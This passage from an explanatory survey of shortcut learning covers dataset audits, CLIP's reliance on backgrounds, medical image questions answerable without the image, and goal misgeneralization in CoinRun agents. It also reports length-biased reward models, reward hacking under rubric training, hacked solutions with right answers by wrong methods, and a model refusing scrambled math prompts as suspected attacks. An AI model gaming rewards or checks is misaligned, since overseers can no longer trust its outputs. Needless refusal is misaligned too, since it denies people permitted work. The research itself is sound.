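A developer can also look for risky cues before there is a model to test. *Data AUDIT* (2023) rates every recorded property of a medical image, such as the patient's age or the year of the scan, on two scales. Utility is how much information the property gives about the diagnosis:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y, measured in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the property A is known. With two equally common answers, a property that agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time has a utility of 0.71 bits, one that agrees 90% of the time has 0.53, and one that agrees half the time has none. Detectability is how well a model can work out the property from the image. A property is dangerous only if it scores high on both, since a model can't use information that the image doesn't reveal.

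*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extended the method to text and other kinds of data under the name G-AUDIT. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026). In a set of medical images, G-AUDIT rated the picture's height and width and the year of collection as the greatest risks. Few people would have thought of picture size, though it could easily reveal which clinic or machine an image came from. In a set of health records, the doctor's specialty was a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

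G-AUDIT lists possible shortcuts, but a model may ignore some of them, like the "always" and "never" pattern. A short list means that few of the recorded properties are both informative and easy to detect. The list can't include unrecorded cues, such as an X-ray's sharpness.

### Estimating outside performance by shuffling

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, estimated the damage from shortcuts without naming any cue or using data from a second hospital. They shuffled the pixels of each X-ray at random, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the overall mix of dark and bright. They then trained and tested a model on the shuffled pictures. If it beat guessing, the data must contain a cue that doesn't depend on anatomy. The estimated AUC at another hospital is

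estimate = home AUC − AUC on shuffled data + 0.5.

For text, they shuffled the words and the letters within words. The table gives six of their eleven comparisons. Small mismatches with the formula come from rounding.

| Task | Home AUC | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 on X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| X-rays, MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
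| X-rays, CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Interstitial lung disease on CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Readmission, from discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Heart conditions on ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Ong Ly and colleagues report that the home AUC was too high by 0.20 on average and their estimate was too low by 0.04. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in these averages. If direction is ignored, the average error over the eleven comparisons was about 0.17 for the home AUC and about 0.05 for the estimate. The estimate was closer than the home AUC in eight comparisons, tied in one and worse in two.

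The models trained on shuffled data averaged an AUC of only 0.52 on shuffled data from elsewhere, so nearly everything they had learned was specific to the original source. ECGs, which are electrical recordings of the heartbeat, were the exception, with an AUC of 0.60. Some heart conditions make the signal larger, and shuffling preserves its size, so the method probably counted a real sign of disease as a shortcut.

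The method can also make the opposite error and miss a cue. In the pictures of stars and moons, shuffling would preserve the number of white pixels but destroy the location, which the first network learned to use. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not detect structural biases like this, and that its estimate is not a lower limit. If a model trained on shuffled images does no better than guessing, a developer can rule out cues in overall brightness and contrast that this kind of model could learn, but not a metal token in the corner.

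### After a search finds nothing

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. In one of its six parts, they found that none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. They couldn't tell whether that part had no surface cues or had cues that a line of code can't express, such as topic or style.

When a search finds no harmful cue in a model, the strength of that evidence depends on the share of harmful cues the search would have found. Suppose that half of all models of some type rely on a harmful cue, and that a search would find 75% of those cues and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a model relies on a harmful cue falls from 50% to 20%. But if the search can express only half of the harmful cues, and finds 75% of those, it finds 37.5% overall, and the chance falls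 only to 38%. Developers can estimate the 75% by planting cues, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and counting how many the search finds. They can't estimate the share of cues the search can express this way, because they can only plant cues they have thought of.

In some fields, researchers can check whether a model uses the intended feature instead of searching for every wrong one. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes an October 2026 paper in *Communications Materials* by Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University. They trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal forms in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns, which record how a material scatters X-rays. Both networks were pre-trained on ordinary photographs, and one was also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. After training on the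 same 250 real patterns, both reached similarly high accuracy.

Attention maps and robustness tests showed that the network without the simulated patterns was using background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the Bragg reflections, the peaks produced by the crystal structure. Physics predicts where those peaks should be, so the researchers could see that a network was using the wrong part of the pattern without first guessing which cue it had found. A radiologist has no such formula for where pneumonia will appear. Even in the alloy, a network that uses the right peaks could also use something else, and only a test that changes the rest of the pattern would reveal it.

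## Larger models and broader training data since 2021

The alloy network's success with extra simulated training data fits the optimistic view that shortcuts result from small models and narrow data. Most of the image models described so far learned their task from a single collection, such as ImageNet or the scans of one or two hospitals. A model trained on images of cows on beaches, in barns and in cartoons should be less likely to rely on grass to recognize a cow. The main evidence for this view comes from CLIP, which was the closest model to people in Burgert and colleagues' tests of shape and texture.

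### CLIP and effective robustness

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together and dissimilar otherwise. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on examples from the task's own dataset.

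The team tested CLIP on ImageNet and on seven other image collections with matching categories. The table shows four of the seven, where "renditions" means paintings, toys and the like.

| Model | ImageNet | New ImageNet test | ObjectNet | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier ImageNet model | 88.3% | 80.2% | 68.5% | 47.6% | 74.7% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% | 60.2% | 88.9% |
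| CLIP with a final layer fitted to ImageNet | 85.4% | 75.9% | 66.2% | 57.4% | 84.2% |

Zero-shot CLIP scored 12 points lower than the earlier model on ImageNet but higher on three of the four other tests. A fair comparison has to allow for the usual link between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy elsewhere. Effective robustness is the accuracy a model has beyond what the usual line predicts:

effective robustness = outside accuracy − β(ImageNet accuracy),

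where β is the line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. For the new ImageNet test, Recht and colleagues' line predicts 1.11 × 76.2% − 20.2% = 64.4% for zero-shot CLIP. It scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness is 5.7 points. Across all seven collections, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and outside accuracy.

Most of this advantage disappeared when the team fitted a final layer to ImageNet's training images. That version scored 1.3 points above the 74.6% that the line predicts for the new test. Its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the seven other collections fell slightly. Radford and colleagues ask whether this gain came from exploiting spurious correlations and say they have no confident answer.

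Zero-shot CLIP's gap is small partly because it didn't learn the cues peculiar to ImageNet, which raise the ImageNet scores of models trained on that dataset. But that can't explain why CLIP was more accurate than the best earlier model on sketches and renditions.

### Which difference mattered

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the use of phrases to name categories at test time, and the training objective. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images alone, since training on more images of the same kind doesn't move a model off the line.

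To test the effect of captions, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained networks on the pictures and captions using CLIP's method, and trained the same image network on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. The networks trained with captions fell roughly on the usual ImageNet line, so captions alone did not make them more robust. The best caption format gave only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, but effective robustness accounts for differences in ImageNet accuracy.

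The team also tried the reverse, using 15 million web images without a language model. They first trained a network on the images alone, then fitted it to categories found by searching the captions for category names. It was about as accurate as a network trained with CLIP's method. Large gains in effective robustness came only from changing the training images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that CLIP models trained on any of six web collections were robust, while those trained on captioned ImageNet images were not.

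Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of web images. Their experiments are good evidence that the choice of images matters more than the captions or the number of images, but web images also differ from ImageNet in other ways. For example, they include many drawings and paintings, so the sketches in a test may resemble CLIP's training images more than they resemble ImageNet. Radford and colleagues suggest that this likely explains CLIP's large gain on renditions.

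Miller and colleagues found that broader pre-training raised models above the line in some settings but not in others. On camera-trap photographs, pre-trained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, while on satellite images both followed the same one. The type of change also matters. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than standard models on naturally collected images, but generally not on the paper's other kinds of test.

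### Animals on unusual backgrounds

A model not trained on ImageNet cannot learn cues found only there, but it can still use spurious correlations that its own training data share with the test, as Radford and colleagues warn in a footnote. For example, photographs on the web tend to show ducks on water. CLIP never trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, yet *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that it recognized 88.3% of the waterbirds on water and only 70.1% of those on land. The second figure is not far above the 63.3% for models given standard training on Waterbirds. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found that when CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, it was right about only 42% of the spiders on a beach, while guessing would give 50%.

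Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that the usual tests flatter CLIP because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They built a test around CLIP's weaknesses instead:

1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and removed unclear ones.
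2. They labeled the background of each photograph by hand.
3. They measured the accuracy of one small CLIP model on each background and kept an animal if this varied by more than 5 points.
4. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, contains 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The small model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. The table compares this model with others.

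| Model | Training images | Easy group | Hard group | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP, used to choose the groups | 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| Large CLIP | 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| Large CLIP | 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Large CLIP | 1 billion, strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Largest CLIP | 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
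| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The first row exaggerates the problem, because the team chose the groups to make that model fail. The other CLIP models, which were not used to choose the groups, still lost 9 to 18 points. Training on five times as many images of the same kind hardly helped, but filtering the images strictly roughly halved the loss, and enlarging the model cut it by about a third. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that the kind of data matters more than the amount.

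Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust on this test than CLIP. The evidence for this is weaker because they did not choose the groups to make ImageNet models fail. Models with similar accuracy on the easy group also sometimes had similar drops, as ResNet-50 and the large CLIP model trained on 2 billion images did.

Backgrounds may not be responsible for the whole drop. A vulture in a tree may also be partly hidden or in a different pose from one in flight. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) measured which regions of a picture led a CLIP model to its wrong answers. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but they traced only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors to the background. Background errors therefore affected 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains only about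 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This method probably undercounts the effect of backgrounds. If an animal resembles two similar species and the background determines which one the model predicts, the animal may still be the region with the most influence. However, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports part of the objection. For two of the better CLIP models, separating objects from their backgrounds hardly changed gaps of about 10% and 6%.

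Agarwal and colleagues then used an image editor to put objects from 33 categories into 20 settings each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some categories to more than 50 points for others. They compared the edited images with unedited photographs, so their result counts any damage from the editing as an effect of the background, unlike Xiao and colleagues' test with swapped backgrounds. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but CLIP clearly still uses backgrounds.

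*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and that larger versions did better still. CLIP did worse when a category's name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the picture contained writing.

### Objects that usually appear together

Many chatbots now accept images, so a user can ask one whether a photograph contains a fire hydrant. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) searched for cues that affect the answers. For each object, the language model GPT-4 proposed up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and filters removed unsuitable ones. An object detector then ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each proposed cue. The team asked each chatbot yes-or-no questions about the object, using the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs, and kept the cue that made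 the most difference to the answers.

The table shows results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The last two columns give the share of photographs without the object that the model labeled as containing it.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
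| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Picking the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect. With 100 photographs in each group and accuracy near 90%, chance alone would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the largest of 20 independent differences would average about 8. The team reports that the real gaps were larger than those from a random baseline, but the first two columns probably still overstate the cues' effect. Objects photographed without their usual surroundings may also be harder to see.

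The last two columns are better evidence. Chance differences are much smaller when a model almost never reports an object that is absent. By the same calculation, they would be 3 or 4 points at a base rate of 2%, well below most of the gaps in the table. The gaps in these columns also can't be explained by some objects being harder to see, because the objects aren't in the images.

Naming the strongest cue in the prompt did not solve the problem. Qwen2-VL reported objects that were not there in 4.8% of photographs with the cue, down from 9.5%, but it also missed slightly more objects that were present. Llama-3.2 barely improved. Simple classifiers trained on the output of an image-processing network had an average gap similar to Qwen2-VL's, so at least part of the bias arises before the language model processes the image data.

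Qwen3.5, the newest of the five models, did best on COCO. But on a set of ImageNet categories, its recognition fell 13.8 points without the cue, compared with 6.7 for the older Qwen2-VL. Hosseini and colleagues caution against using their results to rank models. All five are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Medical questions without the image

Questions about an image can be tested in the same way as pairs of sentences, by removing one part and checking whether the model still answers correctly. *MedQA-MM* (2026) tested 13 configurations of openly available models on multiple-choice questions from six collections of medical images. They averaged 62.6% with everything provided and 54.0% without the image, so the image added 8.6 percentage points. With only the answer options, they averaged 29.7%.

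Some of the 54% may be legitimate, because a question that describes the patient's age and symptoms gives a doctor useful information too. But a benchmark that models can mostly pass this way is a poor measure of how well they read images. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) gives the example of a question from older collections that asks what disease the right lung shows. A model can answer "pneumonia" without using the image, because that is a common answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a finding that further training on text alone can raise scores on medical image questions as much as training with images.

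*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared MedGemma-27B-text, which received only the questions, with models that also received the chest X-rays. The text-only model scored 55.3%. On shared questions, it beat two of the models with images, LLaVA-Med-7B by 4.6 points and the much larger Mistral-Small-4-119B by 10.1. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present, which scores well only if "yes" is usually correct.

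The best models used the images. Gemma-4-26B scored 68.8% overall, and a system that used only the image beat the text-only model by 14.7 points on the questions they shared. As with the sentence pairs, the presence of cues in a test doesn't prove that every model depends on them.

*MedQA-MM* also presents 1,000 questions with fewer such cues, on which models without the image scored 5.2%. Random guessing would score higher on any ordinary multiple-choice test, so the wording of these questions must tend to point to a wrong answer. This makes the set a severe test of whether a model uses the image, but not a neutral measure of its ability.

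### Humanity's First Exam

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in 136 sets of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

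The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their estimated rate of getting a whole set right, with four tries at each of its four questions, averaged 85.8%.

Much of that drop occurs because a model fails a set if it makes one mistake in 16 tries. The same five models got all four tries right on an average of 95.5% of individual questions. If failures on the four questions in a set were independent, the models would pass about 83% of the sets, slightly fewer than they actually passed. The results therefore don't suggest that the models ignored the changes between variants, as the model in Gardner and colleagues' edited-phrase test apparently did. The original questions and their variants were also about equally difficult.

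Kelly and colleagues had a language model classify the wrong answers. It attributed 73% to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. In 8% of wrong answers, the tested model had answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with one condition changed, or had accepted a false premise. These are the clearest signs of a shortcut, because the usual wording no longer goes with the usual answer. If the share were the same for the five best models, such errors would account for about 1 of the 14 points separating them from a perfect score on whole sets.

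The true share could be higher, because a model that reports the usual number of objects without counting them is using a shortcut, but a judge would probably record a counting error. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which could mean that they rely on the same cue or that the picture is hard to read. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from answering the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on another, which a fixed decision rule would not by itself explain.

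Such errors are also less common in ordinary use than on these questions, because the team kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, which is below the best models' scores on the full exam. Nobody tested people on repeated tries or on the variants, so their consistency is unknown.

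## Agents and reasoning models since 2022: right results by unintended routes

Models that play games or write out solutions to problems can also take shortcuts. An agent is a program that chooses a series of actions. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes. Even when the reward measures exactly what the developers want, the agent may learn to get it in a way they didn't intend.

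### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can play levels they have not seen. The game can generate any number of levels, but the coin is always at the far right, so a test on new levels can't distinguish an agent that heads for the coin from one that just heads right.

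Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's success was almost entirely luck. The remaining 3.6 points may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters rather than at finding coins, since it ran past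 coins in plain view and then kept jumping against the end wall.

The same team tested a remedy owned by the company Aligned AI. The method uses unrewarded play on the new levels to produce two candidate goals, and a person picks the right one by looking at two pictures. The retrained agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is an improvement, but the company tested its own method, and only on one game.

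The coin in the training levels also lay next to a wall, so "go to the wall" would have worked as well as "go right". To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The trained network also estimates future reward, and this estimate guides the training. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin did not noticeably change it. The part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had thus learned different cues from the same levels.

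Other games gave similar results. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The agent still relied on location when the cheese's position had varied within a small region around the corner during training, so it could learn the cue even when the cue was imperfect. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks pick up color more easily than shape.

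Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues define it in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) as a case where a model could do the intended task under the new conditions, but its behavior fits a different goal that had also worked in training. The definition concerns only behavior, so the model need not represent a goal internally.

Such a failure can be worse than incompetence. In one of the team's examples, an agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order and trained alongside an expert program that visited them in that order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a program that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. An agent moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

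The team also found the pattern in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples in which the model asks the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression containing them. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was. Every example had included questions to the user, and Gopher had apparently learned to ask questions as well as do the arithmetic.

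### Length as a sign of quality

Chatbot developers can't write a formula for a good answer, so many collect pairs of answers, have people choose the better one, and train a second model, called a reward model, to score the preferred answers higher. They then train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores. Longer answers are over-represented among preferred answers, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), so a reward model can use length as a cue. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't make the answers more helpful.

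In CoinRun, researchers broke the link between the cue and the reward by moving the coin. When the cue is the length of an answer, training itself can break the link. People who write long answers often have more to say, but a chatbot rewarded for length can add words without adding content.

Recent measurements suggest that answer length has a moderate effect on reward model scores, and that the effect varies between models. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The answers the reward model chose were on average 7.5% longer than the ones it rejected. It chose the longest answer 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, so length accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores. Part of this effect may be legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more useful information.

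*One Bias After Another* (2026) removes this ambiguity by using grade-school mathematics questions, for which short and long answers can be equally correct. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, scored wordy answers higher, while state-of-the-art reward models sometimes scored them lower. The paper describes the lower scores as overcorrection, but they still depend on length.

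The link between length and preference also varies within a single test. In one part of the RewardBench2 preferences, Ravuru and Srivastava found a length pattern that doubled an answer's odds of being preferred. In another, length and heavy formatting were mostly associated with the rejected answer. A reward model that always favored long answers would gain accuracy in the first part and lose it in the second.

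Some developers replace the reward model with a checklist, but answers can get longer with a checklist as well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and from 2,067 to 3,444 on a set of health questions. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with items that required something to be absent. The paper does not claim to show that the checklist caused the growth, but it points out that every additional claim adds a chance of error.

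Removing the cue has a drawback, as it did with words such as "not" in sentence pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that reduced the correlation between length and score. Both made the reward model worse overall at predicting people's choices and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Correcting for length works better when only comparing finished chatbots. A 2024 method statistically removes the effect of length from such comparisons, which makes the results agree more closely with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers.

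### The same problem with new numbers or a new layout

A model can do well on a mathematics test by solving the problems or by recognizing them. To tell which, researchers alter a problem without changing the reasoning it requires. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test, used variants of problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Many researchers took its results, which describe the models of that time, as a sign that models' reasoning was fragile.

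Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the process. A language model writes the problem as a formula, and a program checks that the formula gives the original answer. The model then proposes new numbers of similar size, the program computes the new answer, and the problem's text is updated to match. In one problem, Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. In the altered version, she sold 30 in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 30 + 30/5 = 36.

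The team altered only problems that GPT-OSS, the best of three models, had solved in their original form. MAWPS and MultiArith contain shorter, more regular problems.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, altered | MAWPS, altered | MultiArith, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

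Barker and colleagues measure each model's loss on GSM8K from a baseline of 100%, and report losses of 12 points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma4. That baseline is wrong for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma4, which had not solved all the original problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 1,659 of the 2,000 originals, so it solved at most 88% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 altered problems are typical of those 1,885, DeepSeek-R1 lost at most about 7 points. The same calculation gives a loss of at most about 12 points for Gemma4.

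Even the 12-point loss for GPT-OSS may overstate how much it depends on the original numbers. Models' answers vary from one try to the next, so a second attempt at the unaltered problems would probably also have scored below 100%. Some altered problems may also contain errors, since only 39% of the GSM8K problems passed all the checks, compared with 94% and 96% in the other collections. The small losses on MAWPS and MultiArith are clearer evidence that these models hardly depend on the original numbers in simple problems.

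In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) changed the layout of problems from the American competition AIME but kept the numbers. They applied 13 transformations, such as reversing the order of the words, interleaving the text with a second problem, or writing it in a zigzag across a grid. They told the model exactly how to recover the original for every transformation except a simple one that inserted "not not".

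Two of the three frontier models they tested were largely resilient. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but mainly because the model refused many of the scrambled prompts, which the team suspects its safety filters misclassified as attacks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost up to 54% on average and up to 100% on individual transformations.

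These losses are poor evidence of shortcuts in mathematics, because a model has to decode the text before it can start on the problem. Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid and 65% when it ran up and down. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from the decoding. The high scores show that the best models don't depend on the usual layout, but a model that has decoded the text could still recall the answer from its training data. Checking for that requires problems with new numbers.

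Milder changes, such as typos and rewording, do less harm. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found average worst-case losses of 2.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

### Correct answers with the wrong method

Altering a problem tests only the final answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked at the written solutions. They call a solution hacked if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the ability that the problem is meant to test with a method that experts would not accept. Examples include searching numerically, extrapolating from a few cases, and guessing an answer and then checking it. A method doesn't count as a hack just because it differs from the reference solution. To apply the definition, a judge asks three things:

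1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test?
2. Does it bypass the tested ability, or is it an accepted way of using it?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

The team had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each solution went to one expert, who did not know how an automatic judge had rated it. The experts labeled 35.2% of all the solutions as hacked, and 45.9% of those in mathematics. These percentages do not estimate how common hacking is, because the sample deliberately contained many suspicious solutions.

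To cover more solutions, the team used a panel of three language models, none of which could vote on its own solutions. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult expert questions.

The comparison exaggerates the rise somewhat, because the easy problems went only to the strongest models, while the harder problems also went to weaker models such as GPT-4.1. Counting only the strongest version from each family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. The rate also doesn't depend only on difficulty. It was just 16% on PHYBench, a very hard physics test whose answers are formulas, perhaps because a formula is harder to guess and check than a whole number.

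The definition requires a correct answer, but these percentages include wrong ones. The table separates the two for the competition and HLE problems together.

| Model | Correct | Flagged, all solutions | Flagged, correct solutions | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
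| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-4.1 had by far the most flagged solutions, but most of them were wrong, so they did not raise its score. Among the stronger models, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had more correct answers that the panel accepted. The flagging rate fell with each new version in the GPT and Gemini families, but rose from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8.

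Ren and colleagues describe all these rates as lower limits because the panel missed 39% of the solutions that experts called hacked. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts accepted. If both error rates held everywhere, the panel would undercount hacks where the true rate is above about 30% and overcount them where it is lower. The false-alarm rate was evidently much lower on easy problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions. Still, a rate of 8% or 11% for a strong model could consist largely of false alarms.

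### An instruction against shortcuts

If models take shortcuts only out of convenience, they should produce proper derivations when shortcuts are forbidden. Ren and colleagues tried four instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let the model say it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. With the strictest instruction, accuracy on a challenging set of mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were correct and reached without shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%, and models declined to answer 27.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that much of the lost accuracy had depended on shortcuts.

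Of the 13.3 points lost, 6.0 were answers that the panel would have accepted, which supports "much" but not "nearly all". This proportion also differs between subjects.

| Problems | Correct, before and after | Correct and unhacked, before and after | Loss in unhacked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging mathematics set | 50.6% → 37.3% | 41.2% → 35.2% | 6.0 of 13.3 points |
| Mathematics, whole experiment | 52.8% → 44.0% | 41.8% → 40.6% | 1.2 of 8.8 points |
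| Physics | 28.1% → 21.2% | 26.7% → 20.9% | 5.8 of 6.9 points |
| Chemistry | 37.2% → 28.4% | 31.1% → 26.8% | 4.3 of 8.8 points |

In mathematics as a whole, the instruction removed mostly hacked answers, but in physics it removed mostly sound ones. A milder instruction, which allowed a systematic search where that was the intended method, did less damage. It lowered accuracy across the three subjects from 41.5% to 39.8% and left the share of unhacked correct answers almost unchanged, at 35.1% compared with 34.7%. The team built the instructions and the panel's criteria from the same expert labels, so some models may simply have learned from the instruction how to write solutions the panel accepts.

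### Six primes found by search

The paper's example of a hack in mathematics is a model's solution to the problem of finding six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number N. The model started from the sixth root of N, about 200,162, since six nearby numbers with this product must each be close to it. It then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality and multiplied runs of six primes until the product was N.

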